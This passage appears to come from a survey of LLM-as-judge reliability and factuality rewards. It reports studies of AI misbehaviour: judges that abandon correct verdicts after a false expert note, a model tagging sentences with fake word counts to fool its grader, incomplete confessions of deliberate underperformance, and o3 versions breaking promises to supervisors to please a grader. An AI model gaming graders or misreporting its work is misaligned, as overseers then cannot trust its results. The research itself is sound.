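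The first question is meant to stop models from getting a high factual score by saying very little. A response that says only that the company "faced challenges" is faithful to the document but doesn't help the reader. The final score counts such responses as inaccurate, so someone who sees only that number can't tell evasive responses from wrong ones. The factual score before this adjustment is the better measure of factual assessment. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version of the benchmark that keeps the same prompts and updates the judge models.

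### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

A judge with a separate factual question can still settle on an answer first and find reasons for it afterwards. In May 2026, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, proposed a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference to prevent this. The judge compares two summaries of a document in three turns:

1. It writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, and quotes the passages that support each note. It can't give a verdict yet, and it can't edit the notes later.
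2. It scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
3. It combines the scores, names the better summary or declares a tie, and justifies the choice from the notes.

To test the procedure, Tapwal and colleagues attached labels saying that a language model or a traditional program had written each summary. In most of the experiments, one language model had actually written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the labels revealed nothing about quality. The researchers varied the labels in five ways, which they call probes:

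- **Blind** shows no labels.
- **Truth** shows the labels that the experiment treats as correct.
- **Flip** swaps those labels.
- **Placebo** shows a credible-looking badge that carries no information.
- **Reveal-After** shows the swapped labels, then the "correct" ones, and records whether the judge changes its verdict.

The judges were five small open-weight models. The researchers compared the procedure with a prompt that asked for a verdict directly, and with one that told the judge to reason about the same four criteria first but didn't fix any notes. These are the shares of verdicts that changed in the Reveal-After probe:

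| Judge | Direct verdict | Reasoning about criteria first | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

Ties could explain some of this stability, since a judge that always declares a tie never changes its verdict. Without labels, judges using Proof-Before-Preference declared ties about 82% to 94% of the time, which is the right answer for two paraphrases. But judges that reasoned about the criteria first also declared ties 71% to 84% of the time without labels, and they still changed most of their verdicts when the labels changed, so fixing the notes seems to have added stability beyond what ties explain.

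Some of the other label results are harder to interpret. All the movement in the direct verdicts was towards the summary that the labels favoured when the labels were "correct", but almost none was when they were swapped. Both sets of labels were arbitrary for the paraphrases, so they should have had similar effects. This pattern would appear if the verdicts generally drifted towards one of the two positions whenever labels were present, in which case the labels had less influence than the first result suggests.

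Two further tests come closer to measuring entanglement. In one, the researchers padded a summary with redundant text, and in the other they made its tone more assertive without changing its facts. The share of verdicts favouring the altered summary rose by at most 2 percentage points with Proof-Before-Preference, by 4 to 11 with direct verdicts, and by 8 to 14 when the judge reasoned about the criteria first. Reasoning about the criteria therefore made these judges easier to sway. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that judges give an assertive tone too much credit under criteria such as fluency.

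All these results concern which summary the judge preferred, and the study doesn't report whether the accuracy scores changed. It covers only summaries, gives no confidence intervals, and doesn't measure cost or delay, though the researchers expect the three turns to add a modest amount of both. They also stress that ignoring irrelevant cues is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable judge.

The same model still writes the notes and assigns the scores. When judging a summary, it can check each statement against the document. Without a source, a judge that wrongly believes sunlight takes 12 minutes to reach the Earth will note that "12 minutes" is accurate, and the error will carry through to the score. The judge also reads both texts before it writes anything, so tone could affect what it notes and quotes.

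### Writing down the relevant knowledge first

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had judges prepare before they saw the response. In the first of four stages, the judge writes down what an expert would know about the task, including common mistakes. It then lists biases it might have, such as favoring a confident tone, and uses both to write a rubric for that task. It scores the response only in the fourth stage, citing evidence from the text.

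A judge that recalls a relevant fact may still give it no weight. One writing task was a pitch to investors for an education start-up in China. The response proposed an after-school tutoring business and projected 300% annual growth, although a 2021 policy had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind. With an ordinary rubric, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3, and both praised its presentation. After writing down the relevant knowledge, which included the policy, Claude gave it 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7. Gemini still gave it 9.9 and wrote that the pitch turned the policy constraints into a competitive advantage.

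In the wider experiment, the three judges agreed less under the new procedure. The average correlation between their scores fell from 0.64 to 0.43 on responses from DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.67 to 0.53 on responses from Qwen3-235B. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the earlier agreement came from a shared bias toward fluency, formatting and confidence.

Agreement may instead have fallen because the judges had written different rubrics and were no longer scoring the same things. A follow-up test supports this. When each judge wrote its own rubric independently, the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.25. They rose to 0.54 and 0.70 when the judges were given the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but each wrote its own criteria under them. So a fall in agreement after a change of rubric is weak evidence that the earlier agreement was superficial.

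The effect also varied by subject. Agreement rose by 0.27 for academic writing and 0.22 for education, which have shared professional standards, and fell by 0.06 for literature. These figures are hard to reconcile with the large overall drop, because Song and colleagues place finance and politics between these extremes. The discrepancy might arise because the overall correlation also reflects differences between subjects.

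The researchers had no human ratings to compare the new scores with, and they don't claim that the scores are more accurate. Their procedure uses three to four times as many tokens as ordinary judging. A developer who judges many responses to the same prompt can reuse the first three stages, which reduces token use to about 1.3 times that of ordinary judging.

Greater agreement among judges doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, identified the parts of a rubric on which five judges disagreed most and had a model rewrite them more clearly. On a set of news summaries, this raised agreement among the judges by 0.069, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but didn't bring them closer to human annotators. On two other datasets, neither agreement among the judges nor agreement with humans improved enough to meet the criteria the researchers had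 set in advance.

A rubric built from the judge's own knowledge has the same gaps as the judge. The judge with the wrong figure of 12 minutes would write that figure into the rubric and mark down a correct answer. Filling the gaps requires an outside source, such as a document, a search engine or a person.

### Checking one claim at a time

A judge that gives one factual verdict on a whole response can overlook a false sentence among many true ones. Claim-level checking splits the response into short statements and compares each with a source. It could also reduce entanglement, because the checker gets a statement such as "Sunlight takes 12 minutes to reach the Earth" without the elegant paragraph around it.

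Jacovi and colleagues compared ways of prompting judges on about 400 responses that people had already labelled. One prompt asked for a verdict on the whole response, and another worked through separate spans of its text:

| Judge | Unsupported responses accepted, whole → spans | Supported responses rejected, whole → spans |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% → 21% | 7% → 22% |
| GPT-4o | 94% → 65% | 1% → 10% |
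| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95% → 79% | 4% → 10% |

The judges became stricter about all responses, but they also got better at telling supported responses from unsupported ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates grew from 21 to 57 percentage points for Claude, from 5 to 25 for GPT-4o, and from 1 to 11 for Gemini. GPT-4o and Gemini did better with a template that returned its results as structured data than with either of these prompts, but they still accepted 32% and 56% of the unsupported responses, respectively. The percentages imply that only 62 of the responses were unsupported, so they are imprecise. The judges saw the whole response in every version of the prompt, so their fact-checking wasn't fully separate from the rest of their judging.

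*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger form of separation. The researchers took 100 questions and reference answers from Natural Questions and had a language model write five versions of each answer, from a correct paraphrase to one with most of its facts changed. In one example, the date of the American Declaration of Independence changes from 4 July 1776 to 5 August, then to 1781, and in the last version the colonies leave Spanish rule instead of British. The false versions are still fluent, so a judge can't identify them by bad writing.

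An LLM judge scored each version directly, with the reference answer in view. The alternative was a pipeline. A language model splits both the answer and the reference into claims, and a checker decides which claims in one text follow from the other. The final score combines two shares:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports, and R is the share of the reference's claims that the answer covers. If the reference supports four of the answer's five claims and the answer covers four of the reference's five, then P, R and F1 are all 0.8. Polishing the sentences without adding a claim should leave the score the same, provided the polish doesn't affect how the answer is split into claims or how those claims are checked.

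A perfect method would give lower scores as the number of errors rose, so its correlation with the error level would be close to −1. The best direct judges reached −0.74. The pipelines reached −0.82 to −0.87. Llama 3.3 70B took part in both, so it offers the cleanest comparison:

| Method | Correlation with error level | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B as a direct judge | −0.74 | −0.86 |
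| Llama 3.3 70B splits claims, a small classifier checks them | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| GPT-4o-mini splits and checks claims | −0.87 | −0.95 |

The first measure favours the pipeline a little, because the researchers created the error levels by changing progressively more facts, and the pipeline in effect counts facts. A direct judge might reasonably give a history answer a very low score for one wrong date and lower it only slightly for further errors. The rank correlation requires only that scores fall as errors increase, and the pipelines did better on it too. The Llama comparison also changes two things at once, because the pipeline splits the answer and has a second model check it. The September 2026 paper reports experiments from a 2025 workshop paper, so all the models are old.

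Gharsallah and colleagues didn't test changes that don't alter the facts, so they measured a but not b. They mention other work in which specialised fact-checking classifiers gave higher scores to text with empty phrases appended, such as "the document discusses". Claim-level checkers can therefore be entangled too, at least when such text reaches them.

They cite MiniCheck, a small model built for this kind of checking, which matched GPT-4's accuracy on one benchmark at about one four-hundredth of the cost. They also argue that open models make their own pipeline cheaper.

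This procedure hides more of the surrounding text than the others do, but it still depends on the source. If the reference gives 12 minutes, every checker that uses it will accept that figure, whichever company trained the checker. Splitting a response into claims can also drop qualifications, turning "probably about eight minutes" into "eight minutes". And a response made up entirely of true claims can still support a false conclusion, as with the ten safety papers that all rest on one assumption.

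### Hiding the style

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine strategies for reducing bias. They include step-by-step reasoning, a rubric, a majority vote over three calls, and judging each pair in both orders and declaring a tie if the verdict changes. A combined strategy uses the reasoning, the rubric and both orders. If polish biases the judge, the obvious remedy is to remove it before judging, but none of the nine strategies does exactly that.

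To measure style bias, Soumik wrote the same content once with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and once as plain prose. The bias is the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one, so 0 is neutral. Without correction, it was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Some preference for formatting may be reasonable because it can make a text easier to read, but two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred the formatted version only 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for all the judges except GPT-4o.

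Step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias more than any other strategy, and still left most of it in place. It fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The combined strategy did more for agreement with human preferences than for style bias:

| Judge | Style bias, before → after | Agreement with people, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 → 0.73 | 58.0% → 69.5% |
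| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 → 0.35 | 65.0% → 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 → 0.74 | 66.0% → 65.5% |

Claude's verdicts agreed much more with people's, but its preference for formatting grew slightly. A developer who chose a strategy by its agreement with human preferences could therefore keep or even increase this bias.

The best strategy also depended on the material. On the adversarial pairs in LLMBar, judging each pair in both orders lowered accuracy for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11 percentage points, because it turned some correct verdicts into ties. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on these pairs from 74% to 87%.

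The reasoning and rubric strategies each take one call, judging in both orders and the combined strategy each take two, and the majority vote takes three. The combined strategy cost about $0.001 per comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest agreement with people (71.0%), and about $0.015 with Claude.

Soumik recommends putting all responses into the same format before judging, or telling judges to disregard formatting, but tested neither. A short program can easily strip out markdown without changing the words, but the response would keep its length, confident tone and fluency, which matter more for entanglement than bullet points do. Having a model rewrite every response in one neutral style would address more of these features, but it might change the claims, as some of the rewrites by Wu and colleagues did.

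Hiding style reduces b but does not improve a, so a judge that already couldn't tell 8 minutes from 12 would have to guess once it could no longer rely on polish.

### Giving the judge tools

A judge that can run code, query a database or search the web can check an answer instead of relying on its own knowledge or on how the answer reads. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether such judges keep to the evidence they find. The judges reviewed work by AI agents, and automatic checks established whether each agent had succeeded. The researchers then added one sentence to the judge's prompt, claiming that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite of the judge's original verdict.

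In one example, an agent had to add 200 customers to a database. Without the added sentence, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows were there and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. With the sentence, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but then deferred to the expert and failed the work, with a confidence of 0.70 in that verdict.

The example is extreme but not isolated. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the false note overturned 31% of correct verdicts on average, or 26% if every verdict counts equally. The rate ranged from 3% to 77% depending on the judge and task. Even a remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the work and thought it might be incomplete overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average.

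Because the note always contradicted the judge, it also corrected some wrong verdicts. The table gives each judge's accuracy with no notes, with notes only on its correct verdicts, and with notes on every verdict.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | No notes | Notes only where judge was right | Notes on every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |
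| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |

Opus was the most accurate judge without notes and the least accurate when false notes opposed its correct verdicts. Sonnet's better result is less certain, because Sonnet had produced the work in two of the five sets and may have favoured it.

These judges deferred to the note much as people deferred to AI checkers, so they have a large d in the linear model. The study didn't vary how polished the agents' work was, so it doesn't show whether tools reduce b.

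In 67% to 75% of the two Claude models' harmful reversals, the judge investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. A panel of three models classified the reversals, including Opus 4.7, which was also one of the judges and broke any ties. The Claude judges gave way more often when they had taken more steps, though this may only mean that harder cases take longer. They rarely failed by checking too little, whereas the two open-weight judges more often stopped early or invented a reason to change the verdict.

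On the web-research tasks, the closest to fact-checking, false notes of failure overturned 53% of correct verdicts and false notes of success overturned 14%. On four of the five sets, false notes were more likely to make judges reject good work than approve bad work. This pattern is somewhat reassuring if the main worry is accepting falsehoods, but 14% is still a high rate for a note of one unsupported sentence.

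The wording of the note also mattered. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 marked which kinds of error a piece of work contained, and the researchers measured what share of the remaining kinds it added after reading a note. It added 46% to 65% when told that the errors were present, and 22% to 24% when only asked to check for them. Naming a domain expert as the source had about twice the effect of naming an earlier LLM judge (80% against 38%). A developer who has to pass on an earlier finding should therefore probably phrase it as a question.

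Brown and colleagues also tried four defences with Sonnet:

| Defence | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One line telling the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist that requires evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass that overturns failures without specific evidence | 16% | 29% |

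The one-line warning took almost no extra work and was the most effective measure against harmful reversals, but it also prevented more than half of the useful corrections. It still seems worthwhile when the notes are no better than chance. If a judge is right on 75 of 100 cases and receives a contrary note on all of them, it ends up right on 69 without the warning and on about 74 with it. Ignoring notes from a reviewer who is usually right would do more harm. The researchers also wrote the warning knowing what kind of note to expect, so it might work less well against an unfamiliar kind.

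Tools can supply facts the judge lacks, but the same model still interprets the results while seeing the response and any earlier opinions. Withholding those opinions until the judge has recorded a verdict would avoid the deference measured here, and a developer could then compare the verdict with the earlier opinions as separate pieces of evidence.

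## Training experiments with separate rewards for truth and quality

A judge's errors do more damage in training than in evaluation, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. Several groups have therefore scored truth and quality separately and combined the scores. Their results depended partly on how accurate the factual check was and partly on how they combined the scores.

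### From a score to a reward

Most of these studies use a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, a judge scores each one, and the training program compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the advantages, so a judge that is equally lenient towards all responses does no harm here, but a judge that overrates one kind of response does. Even a slight bias can matter because dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences. In a group of two responses, scores of 0.80 and 0.75 give the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0.

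Suppose a group of answers about how long sunlight takes to reach Earth includes two that differ in truth and polish. One is true but plain ("About 8 minutes") and has a quality score of 0.5. The other is polished but false, giving 12 minutes, and has a quality score of 1. The reward is a weighted sum of truth and quality. An entangled judge gives the false answer 0.6 for truth because of its polish, while a separate truth check gives it 0.

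| Reward | True, plain answer | False, polished answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, entangled truth score | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Equal weights, separate check | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 for truth and 0.7 for quality, separate check | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| The same weights and check, with a gate | 0.65 | 0 |

When the weights are equal, the separate check is enough to make the true answer win. In the third row, the false answer wins despite a perfect check, because it gains 0.35 from its extra quality and loses only 0.30 for being wrong. With a perfect check, the false answer wins whenever the weight on truth is below one third, compared with about 0.56 under the entangled score.

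The last row removes this trade with a gate, which multiplies the whole reward by the truth verdict:

R = T × (0.3 + 0.7Q)

Quality still counts, but only among true answers. A polished true answer would get 1.

A gate also makes the reward depend more on the check. If the gate opens for any truth score above 0.5, the entangled score of 0.6 earns the false answer the full reward of 1. Occasional mistakes by the check matter less. Under the gate, the false answer earns more on average only if the check passes it more than 65% of the time, whereas under the ungated sum with these weights it earns more however good the check is. Another drawback is that the gate gives no guidance on questions the model always gets wrong, because every response in the group then gets 0 and none has an advantage.

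### Sums against gates in practice

A few studies have compared the two designs directly, though mostly with side rewards for something other than polish. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes a search agent for medical questions that got a small extra reward for correct formatting. When this was added to the reward for a correct answer, the formatting score rose steadily, but the correctness score fluctuated without improving. Both scores rose when the formatting reward depended on the answer being correct.

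In *H²R* (2026), a model solved maths problems and could earn extra reward for its reasoning process. It got 45.65% of the test problems right with a strict gate, 41.30% with a softer gate and 39.13% with none. These accuracies match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the gap between the strict gate and no gate may be only three problems. Without a gate, 34.2% of the incorrect responses had a high process score.

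Strict gates work less well when the main reward is continuous. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) used a side reward to discourage long responses. If the main reward is 0 or 1, multiplying it by the side reward is equivalent to a gate. With a continuous reward, a gate needs a cutoff, and the cutoffs the researchers tried gave overly short responses and worse results than multiplication. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, recommends a gate that opens gradually, multiplying the side rewards by f/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), where f is the correctness score. The factor is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 at f = 0.5 and 0.73 at f = 1. In the book's example, the side rewards include penalties for cost and redundancy, so the gate also removes those penalties for wrong answers.

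Developers can give truth the same priority in preference data. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely and the other less likely, without a numerical reward. If the people or models who chose between the responses favoured polish, the model will learn to produce polished falsehoods. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) labelled each response as factual or not, and reversed the preference in any pair where the preferred response was false and the rejected one true. The original preference then determined the order only when both responses had the same factual label. They also gave extra weight to pairs that differed in factuality.

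Ordinary DPO raised the rate of factually unreliable answers in five of the seven models tested. In Qwen2-7B, for example, it rose from 18.2% to 23.8%. The modified version had a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven, and a lower rate than the original model in six. The largest drop was in Qwen3-8B, from 42.4% to 8.4%. However, GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so a model that had learned to exploit that judge's mistakes would also have scored well. Qwen2.5-14B's improvement on TruthfulQA, from 50.0% to 58.5% on one multiple-choice measure, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the judge.

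### A single verdict on the whole response

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used an even simpler reward, with no score for quality. Their "binary retrieval-augmented reward" is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the response and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

The prompts came from real conversations with chatbots. For each one, the researchers saved up to ten web pages in advance. During training, a search program picked the eight most relevant passages, and Qwen3-32B compared them with the whole response in one step. A second term in the training objective, the KL penalty, kept the model close to its starting point:

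maximise: reward − β × (divergence from the original model)

The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for its responses have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is important here because nothing else in the objective encourages the model to remain useful.

The researchers compared this reward with two others. In one, a judge scored the overall quality of each response from 0 to 10. The other used VeriScore, which splits a response into claims and calculates the share that retrieved documents support. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

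| Training reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Overall judge score | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

AlpacaEval, one of the ten skill tests, uses a model judge to estimate which answers people would prefer. The tests also cover instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

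Training for the overall judge score made long answers slightly less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised that score by only 0.1, so the reward did little to encourage accuracy.

The binary reward made answers shorter, mostly by removing false claims. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed (8.8 to 8.6). On short questions, the trained model often said it didn't know. It declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of little-known facts, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The model hadn't lost the knowledge, since it was about as accurate as before (20.6% compared with 20.2%) when the researchers required an answer to every question.

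In a further test, Chen, Asai and colleagues kept the same checker but had it rate factuality from 0 to 10 instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. They report that the model then exploited the checker's bias toward certain styles of response. A graded score may be easier to exploit because even a small effect of style changes the reward, whereas a yes-or-no verdict changes only if the effect is large enough to reverse it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody measured how much style moved the ratings. A yes-or-no format also isn't sufficient by itself, since VeriScore remained sensitive to style when it was turned into a verdict with a cutoff at 0.5.

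The comparison with VeriScore may also be a little unfair. The researchers say they stopped training if any skill test fell by more than 10%, but the VeriScore model's AlpacaEval result fell by 23%. It is unclear how the rule applied to that model, and a version from earlier in training might have kept more of its usefulness.

A second group had much less success with the same reward. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, May 2026) reported that the reward barely changed Qwen3-8B's average score on five tests of long answers (65.6 to 65.8) and slightly lowered Qwen3-4B's (60.6 to 59.7), though it raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 61.5 to 68.1. The score combines the share of claims that are correct with the number of correct claims, so it penalises answers with too few correct claims. This doesn't explain the weaker results, because a model that dropped false claims and kept the true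 ones, as in the first study, should have improved on this score as well. Differences in training prompts or settings may be responsible, and the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

### How much to reward "I don't know"

The binary reward gives the same credit for declining to answer as for a correct answer, so a model that maximized only this reward would never guess. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an admission of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer.

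If the model has probability p of being right, guessing earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. If abstaining earns 0, guessing is better only when p is above 50%. If abstaining earns −1, as it does when only right answers are rewarded, guessing is always at least as good, so the model has no incentive to abstain. Rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining put the threshold at 25% and 75% respectively.

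Wei and colleagues tested all of these with Llama-3.1-8B, which had retrieved documents to consult. On CRAG, a set of factual questions, the results were:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

With a reward of 0, the model made fewer than half as many mistakes as before training and gave more right answers. On a subset of very hard questions, it abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest, while the model with a reward of −1 was wrong on nearly the whole subset.

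The researchers conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but their main measure partly guarantees this. It is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so it counts an abstention as 0, just as that reward does. If a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good, 0.5 is the better reward on the figures in the table, so a medical adviser and a trivia game would probably need different rewards.

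*TruthRL* is also a fairly easy case, since its questions have short, known answers and polish is unlikely to affect the verdict. Wei and colleagues tried adding a separate reward for the quality of the model's reasoning, but the simple three-level reward generally worked better.

### Short, evasive and irrelevant answers

When answers are longer, a model has more ways to earn a factual reward without being useful. The easiest is to say less, because an answer with fifty claims is rarely 100% accurate, while a single safe claim can be. In the October 2025 study, which used a binary reward, the model began giving brief, uninformative answers when the KL penalty coefficient β was 0.001, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The model trained on VeriScore instead made general statements that were trivially true.

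Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe a third in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" and it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and accurate, but most of it was irrelevant to the question.

Their reward has a separate part for each of these problems:

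R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

Here T is the total number of claims and F is the number that are correct. The first part rewards accuracy, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. This part is meant to catch irrelevant answers. An answer whose only claim is correct scores 0.50 on the first part, and an answer with 40 correct claims out of 50 scores 0.78. Without the added 1 in the denominator, the short answer would score higher, 1.00 to 0.80. Across six benchmarks, the trained model's share of false claims was on average 23.1 percentage points lower than the original model's, its answers contained 23% more correct claims, and the judge preferred its answers more than half the time.

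This reward is a sum, so a model can still trade accuracy for the judge's approval. The factual part, at least, comes from checking individual claims using search.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, tried to balance accuracy and completeness through what they call dual-fact alignment. Before training, they had the original model answer each question eight times, split the answers into claims, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims became a checklist of facts the model could state. The researchers also used the supported and refuted claims to train a small model that scores a claim's truth without looking anything up.

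During training, the reward combined three factual scores. One measured how much of the checklist the answer covered, another how often it got those facts right, and the third was the small model's average truth score for all the claims. General quality was a separate score with a weight of only 0.1, and there were further terms for length and format. Changing the factual weights in Qwen2.5-14B shows why both sides of the design matter. LongWiki and Factory are two tests of long factual answers, and recall measures how much relevant information an answer supplies:

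| Factual reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki accuracy | Factory accuracy | Factory wins over original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.661 | 0.435 | 0.314 | – |
| Checklist only | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.266 | 81.5% |
| Checklist and truth scores | 0.681 | 0.552 | 0.350 | 65.5% |
| Truth scores only | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.492 | 15.3% |

Rewarding only truth made the model much more accurate, but it nearly halved recall on LongWiki. On Factory, recall was about the same as the original model's (0.243 compared with 0.239). The combined reward improved both recall and accuracy on LongWiki.

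The last column shows a model judge's overall preferences, which on Factory were nearly the reverse of the accuracy ranking. The judge strongly preferred the checklist-only model, whose claims were less accurate than the original's, and rarely chose the most accurate model. It may have been favoring completeness, which is reasonable up to a point. But a developer who chose the weights by win rate alone would have ended up with the model that made some of the least accurate claims.

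The small truth model is a weak point in this design. It takes little compute to run, but it has no access to a source, and the researchers acknowledge that gaps and errors in the original model's knowledge could carry over into training. Checking the training claims against Wikipedia reduces this risk.

Rubrics can cause the opposite problem, because they usually reward a response for what it includes. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) found that a model trained to cover as many rubric items as possible wrote longer answers with more unnecessary and false content. On a set of medical questions, judges preferred its answers to the original model's only 10.6% of the time.

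Their alternative counts a sentence as good only if it is both true and necessary, which acts as a gate on each sentence. The reward is the harmonic mean of the share of good sentences and the coverage of the rubric. An answer that covers 90% of the rubric with only 10% good sentences has an ordinary average of 0.50 but a harmonic mean of 0.18, so high coverage can't make up for mostly bad content. The new reward raised the win rate to 68.0% and made answers about 2.6 times shorter than coverage training did, with similar coverage. It also did better than adding truth and necessity to the rubric as two more items, so something closer to a gate again did better than a sum. The grader that checked truth during training was an ordinary language model with no retrieved documents, so false claims that it judged true would still have passed.

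### Reports rewarded only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different approach, which leaves the reward for the main answer unchanged. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a report, called a confession, after its answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties.

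A separate reward model scores only the report, for honesty and completeness. This score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a task therefore keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets more by admitting it. If the two rewards were added together and a confession lowered the reward for the main answer, the model would have a reason not to confess.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, including those in which it behaved well, so it must have failed to admit a higher share of its violations.

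The reward model for confessions can make mistakes too, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty can still be the best strategy. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance. The model will learn the trick. If a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling the reward model, an honest confession is the better choice as long as it convinces the reward model more than 50% of the time. That should be easy, because the model can point to the trick.

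OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. The task was to write sentences of exact lengths, and the model learned to put numbers such as "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The judge became worse at spotting failures in the main answers as training went on. The same judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

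The argument is strongest for deliberate tricks, where the model has the evidence, and weaker for factual errors. A model that has wrongly learned that sunlight takes 12 minutes to reach the Earth has nothing to confess, and OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from this kind of honest confusion. A report that finds no problems is about as hard to verify as the answer itself. Only the rewards are separate. The same model writes both the answer and the confession, so the confession isn't the independent check that oversight schemes need. It could still reveal when a model knowingly gave a false answer because it was more polished than the true one.

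Barak and colleagues found that later training generally made the model better at admitting bad behaviour, but worse on a test of whether it would admit to deliberately underperforming. In most of those cases it admitted giving wrong answers but not why. They also point out that a model may answer honestly about the things a report is required to cover and never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

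### Models that learn what the grader wants

All these methods are meant to make the reward a better measure of what developers want. A model could learn to be accurate or learn to predict what its grader will accept, and the two look the same as long as the grader is right.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

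| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

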